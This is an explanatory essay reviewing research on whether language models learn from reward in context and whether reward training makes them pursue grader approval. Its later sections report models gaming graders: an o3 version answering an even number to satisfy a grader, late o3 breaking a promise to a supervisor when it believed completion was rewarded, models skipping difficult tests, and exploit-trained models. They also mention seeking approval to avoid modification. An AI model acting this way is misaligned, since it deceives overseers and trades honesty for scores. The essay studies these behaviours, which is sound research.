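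In 100 runs of 30 episodes each, with random picks in the first seven episodes, the model scored significantly above chance and often found the best route. A version with 8 billion weights scored at about chance. The researchers then fitted three simple learners to the larger model's picks. One used prediction errors to learn the long-term value of each pick, one considered only immediate points, and one repeated earlier picks. On a measure of fit where lower is better, they scored 2,729, 2,864 and 5,745, respectively. The long-term learner fitted best, as expected if the model's first pick depends on points that arrive after the second.

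Demircan and colleagues looked for prediction errors inside the model using sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that represent a layer's activity with a few active features. One feature in layer 34 of 80 correlated with the fitted learner's prediction errors at r = 0.58, so the two shared about a third of their variance. Setting this feature to zero lowered the model's scores and made its choices less like the fitted learner's. Setting the layer's least correlated feature to zero did not make the choices less like the learner's.

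This is better evidence than a correlation, because the feature evidently affects what the model does. But it does not meet Shea's criterion, because the researchers did not show that the feature revises the model's estimates in proportion.

In the second task, Llama had to predict the next move of a program learning to cross a five-by-five grid, where the goal gave 1 point and every other square gave −1. The prompt contained a record of the program's moves and rewards so far. Llama predicted better when the record showed the true rewards than when it showed random ones. Removing the rewards also made its predictions worse, but only later in the record, after the program had done most of its exploring. Swapping the plus and minus signs had a smaller effect than removing the rewards, presumably because the goal was still the only square with a different reward.

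Four features in this task correlated with the program's prediction errors at 0.75 or more, and silencing them made Llama's predictions worse. These correlations are stronger than the one in the fruit game but less relevant to desire, because a system can use what another agent wants to predict its next move without wanting the same thing.

The third task had no rewards. Llama received a list of words produced by a random walk through a hidden network of 15 linked words, and had to predict the next word. Some of its features again resembled prediction errors, this time of the form

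δ = visit(now) + γM(next) − M(now)

Here visit(now) marks the current word, and M(now) and M(next) are the visits to each word that the learner expects from the current and next positions, with later visits counting for less. This is the usual formula with visits in place of reward. The best feature had a correlation of 0.60 with these errors, and silencing it cut the model's accuracy from 24.3 to 18.9 percent, out of a best possible 25 percent. An error signal can therefore have the right form and contribute to what a model learns without involving reward. To count such a signal towards the learning test, a researcher also has to show that it tracks reward.

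### Improving from a score

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, report large practical gains from putting numerical rewards in the prompt. After each attempt at a task, they added the attempt and its score to the context and asked the model to try again. In the most successful version, they alternated between asking for something new and asking for an improvement on the best attempts so far.

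One of their tasks was the Game of 24, in which the model must combine four given numbers by arithmetic to make 24. With the record, GPT-4.1 solved 90 of 100 problems at least once within 50 attempts. Independent attempts without the record solved 49, even though a perfect checker picked the best attempt. Two methods in which the model criticizes its own work in words solved 47 and 44.

On ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, the method outperformed the alternatives by about 20 percent. The gains in competition mathematics were less consistent. With the method, Qwen3-32B solved 47 percent of the problems from the AIME competition, compared with 23 percent unaided and 43 percent with the better self-criticism method. With the model's reasoning mode on, self-criticism did slightly better than numerical rewards on AIME.

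The record clearly helped, but it is less clear that the rewards did. In the Game of 24, GPT-4.1 produced the scores itself by rating each step of its solution from 0 to 3, so they contained no information from outside the model. Song and colleagues found that performance fell when they set every reward to zero or left the rewards out. But setting every reward to zero marks even good attempts as failures. In the version without rewards, the instructions also changed to require a different answer every time. These comparisons did not include random or flipped rewards.

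Another of their tests is more convincing because the model had no way to work out the answer. It had to write the abstracts of papers published after its training data ended, and was scored on how much of the real wording it reproduced. Its scores kept rising over 200 rounds, while scores from independent attempts and self-criticism soon levelled off. But this kind of score does not itself penalize extra words, so part of the rise could come from longer texts.

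Song and colleagues also examined attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine how much it draws on each piece of its context. In Qwen3-32B, 597 of 2,048 heads (29 percent) gave significantly more or less attention to responses with high rewards, compared with about 5 percent expected by chance. But those responses also differ from the others in content, and perhaps in their place in the prompt, so the heads may be responding to these differences rather than to the reward number. Models like GPT-4.1 have also had reward training, so even a perfect result with them could not show that learning from reward in context arises without a reward-driven outer loop.

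### When the rewards are false

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, made the missing comparisons. They had Qwen-3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, repeatedly attempt 40 tasks from each of two programming benchmarks and ScienceWorld. The prompt listed the model's earlier attempts with true, flipped, random or no rewards. The reward for a program was the fraction of tests it passed, so flipping turned 0.9 into 0.1.

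In all four conditions, the model did better than without a record, and by similar amounts. Flipping the rewards slightly lowered scores on the programming tasks. On one programming benchmark, final scores averaged 0.028 higher with true rewards than with random ones (95 percent confidence interval −0.042 to 0.098), so the data don't rule out a modest benefit from true rewards. Repeating the ScienceWorld experiment with Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results.

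Kwon and colleagues then tested six models on 30 problems from each programming benchmark, for a total of 360 pairs of task and model. This time they gave each model the same five attempts in every condition and varied only the rewards.

| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| No improvement from seeing the attempts | 213 |
| Improvement, but random or flipped rewards worked at least as well | 133 |
| Improvement, and true rewards worked best | 14 |

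The last row may understate the effect of reward, because a tie counts towards the row above. If a model solved a problem every time in all three conditions, for example, we can't tell whether it used the rewards. Ties were probably common, because true rewards came out best in only 14 of the 147 pairs with an improvement. With no ties and no effect of reward, they would have come out best in about a third of those pairs, or 49.

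A more sensitive measurement looked at how likely Qwen-3.5-9B was to reproduce a particular attempt:

effect of showing it = log P(attempt, with it in the prompt) − log P(attempt, without it)

averaged over the attempt's tokens, the words and word fragments that make it up. Showing the model its worst attempt, with no reward attached, raised this log probability by 0.416, which makes each token about 52 percent more likely. Attaching a reward changed the figure by at most 0.058, or 14 percent of the effect of showing the attempt.

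That percentage depends on the comparison. The effect was 0.360 when the worst attempt carried its true, low reward and 0.474 when it carried a false, high one. The difference, 0.114, is 27 percent of the effect of showing the attempt. The model's response to reward was in the right direction and not negligible, but copying was much stronger. The worst attempt appeared in 2.5 percent of new answers when it was shown with its low reward, compared with 0.7 percent when the model had seen no attempts. Moving the best attempt to the end of the list raised its rate from 3 percent to more than 13 percent, whereas changing its reward shifted the rate by at most 1.4 percentage points.

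The model's earlier programs helped about as much when damaged as when intact. On one programming benchmark, the average reward was 0.245 with the intact programs in the prompt, 0.243 after the researchers shuffled the lines, and 0.242 after they inserted errors that stopped the programs from running. The average was only 0.122 with programs for a different task. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the models were mainly picking up the general form of a relevant answer, as language models also do from examples without rewards.

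Model size may be one reason this result differs from the one in Llama 3 70B. Kwon and colleagues tested open models with 4 to 9 billion weights and three small or mid-range commercial models, none with more than 100 billion weights. Llama with 8 billion weights also failed the fruit game.

The other is the choice of task. A competent programmer can often see that a program is wrong without a score, and should distrust a failing score for a working program. So ignoring flipped rewards may be good judgement. In the fruit game, by contrast, only the points reveal which route is best. Kwon and colleagues note that their experiments do not fully cover cases where the rewards conflict with what the model already prefers. The wording of the reward may also matter. When they replaced numbers with labels from "failure" to "success" in ScienceWorld, flipping the rewards did more damage.

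### Value or confidence?

A language model might also predict reward when its prompt contains none. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, define the value of an unfinished answer as the probability that the model will get the problem right. They trained a small network, called a probe, to predict this value from the activity in one layer of the model. The probe did about as well using fewer than 1 percent of the layer's units, which they call value neurons, as it did using all of them.

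They then silenced 1 percent of the units in a single layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and gave it 500 mathematics problems. The table shows results averaged over layers 2 to 5.

| Silenced units | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75.2% |
| Value neurons | 20.3% |
| Random units | 74.6% |
| Units chosen by a probe for the next word | 76.4% |
| Units chosen by Wanda, a general measure of importance | 65.8% |

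Silencing value neurons in layer 2 reduced accuracy to 37.0 percent, and silencing those in layer 5 reduced it to 1.2 percent. Silencing the layer 2 neurons also reduced accuracy on two other reasoning tests but hardly changed it on two tests of factual recall.

These units clearly matter for solving mathematics problems. Whether they represent value is harder to say, because in this experiment value and confidence are the same number. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so the expected reward is just the probability of being right. Varying what a correct answer is worth would separate the two:

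expected reward = probability of being right × points for a correct answer

Suppose a model has a 60 percent chance of solving a problem worth 10 points and a 90 percent chance of solving one worth 1 point. The expected rewards are 6 and 0.9 points, so a unit that tracks value should be more active on the harder problem. A unit that tracks confidence should be more active on the easier one.

Other results also leave confidence as a possible explanation. Xu and colleagues use the units to predict, before the model starts its answer, whether it will be correct. Across four models and two benchmarks, their predictions scored 0.67 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Question length alone scored 0.62 and was the better predictor for the smallest model, so the units may partly reflect how hard a question looks. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues describe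 units that regulate a narrower kind of confidence: how sure a model is of its next word, which is different from how likely it is to reach the right answer.

Xu and colleagues call their interventions preliminary. A probe trained on different answers might select different units. The selected units also overlap with units whose activity is unusually large, so silencing them could do general damage. The test results are partly consistent with general damage, because a long calculation has more steps that can go wrong than a short factual answer does.

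The silenced model had already had reward training, but the units do not seem to come entirely from that training. Xu and colleagues also selected the top 1 percent of units in the original model, before reward training. The overlap they report implies that about 44 percent of the selected units were the same in both models, compared with about 1 percent expected by chance. Next-word prediction may therefore be enough to produce an estimate of success. But the model received no rewards in its prompt, so the experiment concerns its estimate of success and doesn't test whether it learns from reward in context.

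### Transformers trained to learn from reward

Engineers can also train a transformer to learn from reward in context. In algorithm distillation, a transformer learns to predict the actions in long records of another program's learning. Because the program gets better during each record, the transformer learns to imitate improvement. A decision-pretrained transformer instead receives a record of actions and rewards from a task, along with the current state, and learns to predict the best action in that state. Neither method uses reward in the outer loop.

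The transformer in *From Memories to Maps* is of the second kind. The researchers froze its weights and tested it on grids where the reward's location and the appearance of every square were new, so it could not have learned the reward's location during training. Once its record included one encounter with the reward, it did almost as well as possible. In more than 60 percent of simulations it took a shortcut that was not in the record, compared with 2 percent for random behaviour.

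In the grids, the model worked out the direction of the reward from its current position and headed that way. In branching mazes, it marked the remembered moves that lay on the route between the entrance and the reward. If it was not on that route, it went back towards the entrance. Neither method is ordinary value learning or planning. The researchers could read an estimate of value from the model's activity in the mazes, but only within two or three steps of the reward, too short a range to guide its choices. A system can thus learn quickly from reward and pursue it without relying on a graded expectation of reward.

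In the method of Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable In-Context Q-Learning*, the engineers build value in. Their transformer has separate outputs for the policy, the value of a situation (V) and the value of an action (Q). Training reduces the square of a familiar error,

r + γV(next) − Q(now)

and makes an action more likely the more its Q exceeds V. The outer loop here does use reward. After training, the weights stay frozen and the context, empty at first, fills with the agent's experience. The policy output chooses the actions, while the value outputs served to teach it during training. As in Wang and Kurth-Nelson's agent, these value estimates need not be what moves the frozen network to act.

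### Controls for a claim of reward learning

To show that a language model learns from reward in context, an experimenter has to change one thing at a time. If a change doesn't affect performance, the improvement came from something else.

| Comparison | What an unchanged result suggests |
|---|---|
| Same number of attempts, none in the prompt | The gain came from extra tries |
| Same attempts, no rewards | The gain came from seeing attempts |
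| Same attempts, random rewards | The gain did not depend on which attempts earned more |
| Same attempts, flipped rewards | The model was not favouring whatever had the higher number |

Random rewards remove the information about which attempts were good, while flipped rewards keep it but reverse its direction, as the swapped signs did in Llama's grid. A model that used rewards only as evidence could in principle detect a consistent reversal and correct for it. The task should also be one where the model cannot judge its attempts without the reward, and the experimenter should vary which option gives the most reward, so that a preference for the word "left" is not mistaken for learning. Wang and colleagues' bandits meet both requirements.

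Random rewards are a useful control for the outer loop as well. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) examines why language models can improve even when their weights are trained on random rewards. Two checkpoints (saved versions) of the model OLMo-2 were trained on the same answers with the same random rewards, and one improved more than the other. Improvement during reward training therefore doesn't prove that the model learned what the reward was for.

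### The four tests

Llama 3 70B seems to pass the action test for points in the fruit game, since the points in its context lead it to picks that earn more. But the prompt told it to collect as many points as possible. If the prompt had asked for as few as possible, the model could have used the same record to avoid points, like the imagined bandit network with the reversed training signal. Its pursuit of points therefore seems to depend on the instruction and on a tendency, stored in the weights, to follow instructions.

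The models in Kwon and colleagues' experiments do worse on this test. Seeing a failed program made Qwen-3.5-9B more likely to write it again, even when the program's low reward was shown with it. A desire for reward would not lead the model to do this.

Llama is the best candidate among the ordinary language models on the learning test, because the feature in layer 34 tracks prediction errors about points and the model plays worse without it. Llama still passes only partially, because the experiment did not meet Shea's criterion. Instructing the model to collect few points would help here too. If the feature still rose when points were unexpectedly high, it would be tracking errors in predicting a number rather than a reward.

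For the expectation test, the fruit is a cue for the points that follow. Llama has features that correlate with the long-term value of its picks, so the better fruit probably raises its estimate of the points to come. The units that Xu and colleagues found respond to the prospect of a correct answer. These units would pass the test only if a correct answer is a reward for the model, and the experiment doesn't establish that.

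The persistence test is the hardest one for a preference formed in context to pass. Llama's preference for one fruit can last through many episodes, but only while the record of past scores stays in the prompt. Anyone can restore the preference by pasting the record into a new conversation, or reverse it by editing the points. Such a record is not the kind of lasting organization that Schroeder and Pober require of a standing desire. The ability to use the record lasts because it is in the weights, but a model trained only on next-word prediction did not acquire that ability through reward.

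## Checking what reward training makes language models pursue

Developers usually follow next-word training with reward training. The model attempts a task, a grader (a program or another model) scores the attempt, and the training algorithm uses the score to adjust the weights. This gives the language model an outer loop driven by reward, like the one that trained Wang and colleagues' bandit networks. But those networks also received each reward as an input, whereas a language model in ordinary reward training never receives its score, because the grader produces it after the attempt ends and the next task begins with a fresh context.

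Such a model can't learn from its rewards within a context, because the context contains none. It can only respond to what it reads or infers about how it will be graded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a late training version of OpenAI's o3. The prompt was a request for a random odd number, but it also contained stray metadata about a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should produce an even number and answered 4. The researchers picked this transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

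### Training over several attempts

Engineers can restore the inner loop by training a model on several attempts at the same task. LaMer, the method that Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, gives the model up to three attempts. After each failure, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong and what to try next, and both the attempt and the reflection stay in its context. A trial ends at the first success, so the start of another attempt shows that the previous one failed, even without a numerical reward.

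The outer loop credits each action with rewards from later attempts as well as from its own:

G = g(this attempt) + 0.6 · g(next attempt) + 0.6² · g(the attempt after that)

Here g is the discounted reward within one attempt, counted from the action onwards in the current attempt and from the start in later ones. The training objective is the expected value of G at the start of the first attempt. Suppose the model fails twice and then earns a reward of 1. If we ignore the discount within attempts, its actions in the first attempt get a credit of 0.36 and those in the second get 0.6, whereas ordinary reward training would give them none. A move that loses a game of Minesweeper but reveals where the mines are can therefore become more likely. The algorithm also trains the reflections, using the reward from the next attempt.

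Jiang and colleagues tested LaMer on Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. Compared with ordinary reward training, LaMer raised the model's success rate by 11 percentage points on Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), 14 points on Minesweeper and 19 points on WebShop (a simulated online shop). Both kinds of training used the same number of attempts per weight update. A fourth task, ALFWorld, consists of household chores described in text.

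The untrained model solved 12.1 percent of the Sokoban puzzles within three attempts when asked to reflect on its failures, compared with 12.9 percent when it simply tried again. So the outer loop seems to have taught the model to use its failures well, much as it taught the bandit networks to use payoffs.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, reward improvement instead. The reward for each attempt is its score minus the score of the previous attempt, and over three attempts these differences add up to

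(R₁ − 0) + (R₂ − R₁) + (R₃ − R₂) = R₃

Only the last score counts towards this total, so a model that fails twice and then succeeds does as well as one that succeeds every time. The updates discount later attempts, which weakens this equivalence a little. MAGE's memory between attempts consists of the model's own reflections. In two of the tasks, tic-tac-toe and a simple form of poker, the model plays several games against an opponent with a fixed strategy. It isn't told the strategy, so it has to work out the opponent's weaknesses.

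Yang and colleagues also used Qwen3-4B. Their results, as percentages of tasks solved, include the best of the ordinary reward-training methods they tried:

| Task | Ordinary reward training | LaMer | MAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple poker | 65.6 | 59.4 | 65.6 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 41.4 | 60.2 | 67.2 |
| ALFWorld | 88.3 | 89.8 | 91.4 |
| Sokoban | 71.9 | 68.8 | 77.3 |
| WebShop | 79.7 | 70.3 | 100.0 |

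LaMer did worse than ordinary reward training on three of these tasks, including two on which Jiang and colleagues had found clear gains. One difference between the studies is that Yang and colleagues let the model reason at length before acting, while Jiang and colleagues turned that mode off. MAGE's success rate on Sokoban rose from 40.6 percent on the first attempt to 77.3 percent with further attempts. This rise overstates how much the model learned between attempts, because Yang and colleagues count a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once, and extra tries help even a model that learns nothing. The comparison with ordinary training is more informative because both methods get the same extra tries.

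These models have the two loops that the question about desire requires. The inner loop does fairly well on the learning test, since the model represents an attempt as having failed and then changes what it does. But what it learns looks like a means to a goal it was already given. If a reflection records that the opponent never defends the corners, the model may go for the corners in order to win, which the task description had already told it to do. To test whether the reflection carries the preference for corners, an experimenter could swap in one written about a different opponent, as with the hidden states of the bandit networks, and see whether the model's play changes.

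### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that pursues a high score behaves like one that pursues the task, as long as the grader rewards what the task calls for. Højmark and colleagues separated these goals by changing what models believed about their graders. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on those beliefs.

The researchers gave the models further training on made-up news articles, academic papers and textbooks that treated false information about the grader as fact. They didn't just put this information in the prompt because a capable model might not believe it, or might recognize a test and do whatever it thinks the testers want. In one transcript, a model chose the user's preference because it expected graders to reward that choice.

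For one copy of a model, these documents described a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, and users who prefer ordinary loops. A second copy got documents with the two preferences reversed. The measure is

grader gap = rate of comprehensions in the first copy − rate in the second copy

If the first copy uses comprehensions 70 percent of the time and the second 40 percent, the gap is 30 points in the grader's favour. If the documents only primed the model to use comprehensions, both rates would rise and the gap would stay near zero.

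Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of o3 saved at different stages of a single training run, which aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. When the documents instead set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against an invented EU regulation, the gap stayed small and changed much less. The training apparently had not made the model more deferential in general.

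A further experiment concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then found that it couldn't complete its task without the tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewards completing the task and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty, and the other set reversed this. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports how often the model broke its promise, from about 300 tests per figure:

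| What the model had learned that the grader rewards | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. The late version broke promises at a rate close to 87 percent before it read any of the documents, so they did not teach it to break promises. The belief that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour.

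This is strong evidence on the action test. When the researchers changed the model's belief, its action changed too, as we would expect if the model wanted the grader's approval. To check the method on models with known leanings, they also trained three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one to flatter the user, one to flatter the grader and one to flatter OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each copy showed the largest gap in favour of the party it had been trained to flatter.

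The evidence that reward training causes this tendency is good, but it all comes from one training run of o3. The versions of o3 differ in how much reward training they had, so that training is the obvious explanation for the trend. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 4, 2026), vigji looked for the same effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its reward training, and did not replicate it. Reward training may only have this effect in some models, or when there is enough of it.

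What the model wants is less clear. It might want the grader's approval for its own sake, or as a way to avoid modification and protect some other aim. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking. An experimenter could try to tell these apart by convincing the model that the grader's verdict will have no effect on its weights or its future use. Approval would then be useless as protection, but a model that wanted it for its own sake would still pursue it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the assumptions that make reward-seeking plausible also make a family of related aims plausible.

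The inner loop is unlikely to carry such a desire, because in these experiments no rewards arrived in the context for the model to learn from. The tendency to side with the grader was present at the start of each new conversation, so it must depend on the weights, as must the beliefs that the researchers instilled. In that sense, the tendency passes the persistence test. However, Højmark and colleagues think reward-seeking depends on the situation, so a model may reason about graders in tasks that resemble its training but never in ordinary conversation.

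### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues present a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. This could help explain why reward training might produce reward-seeking in one model and not in another. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

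If a model receives 1,000 rounds of reinforcement in a single programming environment, all of them could reinforce a narrow habit, such as marking difficult tests to be skipped. If engineers spread the same 1,000 rounds over 100 different environments, each local habit gets about ten. But the strategy of working out what the grader checks could work in all 100 environments, so every round could still reinforce it. *Physics of RL* had already proposed this hypothesis with a toy model, in which enough variety makes reward-seeking dominate even when it is very rare at the start.

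The prediction fits the argument by Hubinger and colleagues that a network's lasting aims will tend to concern whatever stays the same across its training tasks. When a model trains on thousands of otherwise unrelated tasks, a grader may be one of the few things they share. Meta-reinforcement learning also relies on varied tasks to produce a fast learner, so training that gives a model a good inner loop might also make it more likely to seek reward.

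But doing what the user intended also works in every environment if the graders are accurate, so training on varied environments doesn't by itself favor reward-seeking. The two strategies earn different scores only when a grader makes mistakes, and reward-seeking then scores higher.

A trait can also spread without being a strategy for anything. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, to track traits that merely happen to accompany success. Suppose a model writes ten answers to a question. Five are correct, five open with a summary, and four answers are both. The covariance between opening with a summary and being correct is

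0.4 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15

Because this covariance is positive, rewarding correct answers makes opening summaries more common, even though the grader ignores them. If the covariance were negative, they would become rarer. If none of the answers had opened with a summary, training could not have changed how often summaries appear. An increase in summaries does not show that the model has come to want to write them, or that someone rewarded them.

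### Trying harder for a preferred outcome

Language models' answers also show preferences about matters unrelated to graders. When researchers repeatedly ask a model to choose between two outcomes, its choices form a fairly consistent ranking, with more lives saved above fewer and elephants above cockroaches. Some people have inferred from this that models have values much as humans do. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* (2026) tests whether these preferences also motivate behavior.

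The experimenters needed tasks on which a model's effort can vary. Telling models to do their absolute best didn't raise their scores on standard tests of science, mathematics and programming, presumably because they already do their best on those. It did improve their persuasive essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. The experimenters then told seven models that they were entering a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas, from either the top or the bottom third of that model's ranking. Three other models judged the entries without seeing what was at stake.

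None of the seven models wrote reliably better for the outcomes it preferred, on any of the tasks. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives made no difference compared with a competition that had no such prize. The experimenters also tracked 59 features of the texts, such as length and the use of rare words, and counted how many moved in the direction the judges liked:

| Change to the prompt | Features that moved in the better direction |
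|---|---|
| Urging the model to try harder | 88.1% |
| Calling it "world-class" instead of "skilled" | 66.1% |
| Offering an outcome it prefers | 52.5% |
| Offering a harmful outcome | 40.7% |

Chance alone would produce about half, so the preferred outcomes had no visible effect. A reader of the study objected that the models probably realized the sponsors were fictional. The experimenters replied that the models' written reasoning rarely showed such suspicion, and that harmful outcomes did affect the writing even though they appeared in the same kind of prompt. The second point also counts against the worry that the preferred outcomes had no effect because the prompt told the models to focus solely on the essay's topic.

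The result convinces me that we can't infer a set of desires from a consistent ranking. The preference for saving pandas fails the action test because it didn't lead the models to do what would have helped the pandas. The result is weaker evidence that the models have no desires at all. When the prize was research into weapons designed to harm particular ethnic groups, the models that didn't refuse wrote worse entries, which made the prize less likely. Something that wanted to prevent the research would behave this way, but a general reluctance around harmful topics could have the same effect.

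The design also can't detect reward-seeking. Every version of the prompt mentioned judges, so a model that wanted their approval would have tried equally hard for every prize. The findings therefore don't conflict with the results on o3. Developers presumably never rewarded these models for saving pandas, but they do reward them for following instructions and avoiding harm, and the prompts that made a difference were about instructions and harm. This suggests that training shapes what moves a model to act more than what it picks from a list, but the experiment didn't compare models before and after reward training.

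### Can a language model have desires at all?

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that, on nearly every theory of mind, beliefs and desires require internal representations and dispositions to act. They think language models clearly have the representations. One of their examples is a small model that other researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with no description of the board or the rules. A probe could read the state of each of the 64 squares from the model's activity with an error rate of 1.7 percent. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation, including that the states carry information, affect behaviour and result from a process of selection.

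They reach no firm conclusion about dispositions to act. For them, the crucial question is whether a model's outputs are stable enough that pursuing a goal is the best explanation of them. A model's behaviour in games suggests that goal pursuit might be the best explanation, but they consider the data inconclusive.

In the grader experiments, a late version of o3 favoured the grader in many different programming tasks and in two tests of honesty. This is the kind of stability that Goldstein and Levinstein ask for. The stated preferences in the writing competition lack this stability, since they appear in one format and disappear in another.

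Goldstein and Levinstein locate representations in a model's activity rather than its weights. If they are right, a model that is reasoning about its grader represents the grader in its activity at that moment. Between conversations, only the weights remain, and they hold at most a standing tendency to form such representations and act on them. This resembles the storage view of desire, but Goldstein and Levinstein don't discuss the two learning loops. Their argument also doesn't depend on reward training, because they count next-word training as a selection process too.

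### Training by reward and wanting reward

A model trained by reward does not necessarily want reward. As Turner argues, reward can strengthen a behaviour without the system representing reward at all. Højmark and colleagues mention a well-known case in which researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Reward produced this tendency, but the agent pursued neither reward nor the coin. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) describe such unintended goals as common when agents leave the environments they trained in. They studied over 100 training sequences to learn how to predict these goals.

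Training that uses no reward can also give a system an aim that concerns reward. Højmark and colleagues trained a copy of gpt-oss-120b to flatter its grader by having it imitate examples, and it came to favour whatever it believed the grader wanted.

Cheating does not prove that a model desires reward either. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might skip difficult tests out of narrow habit, without reasoning about how it is scored. A model that does pursue reward might never cheat if it believes that its grader rewards honest work. Broad training in cheating does seem to encourage a general tendency to pursue reward. A version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit its graders showed a grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less for a version of another model, Kimi K2.5, in which the cheating was less firmly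 established.
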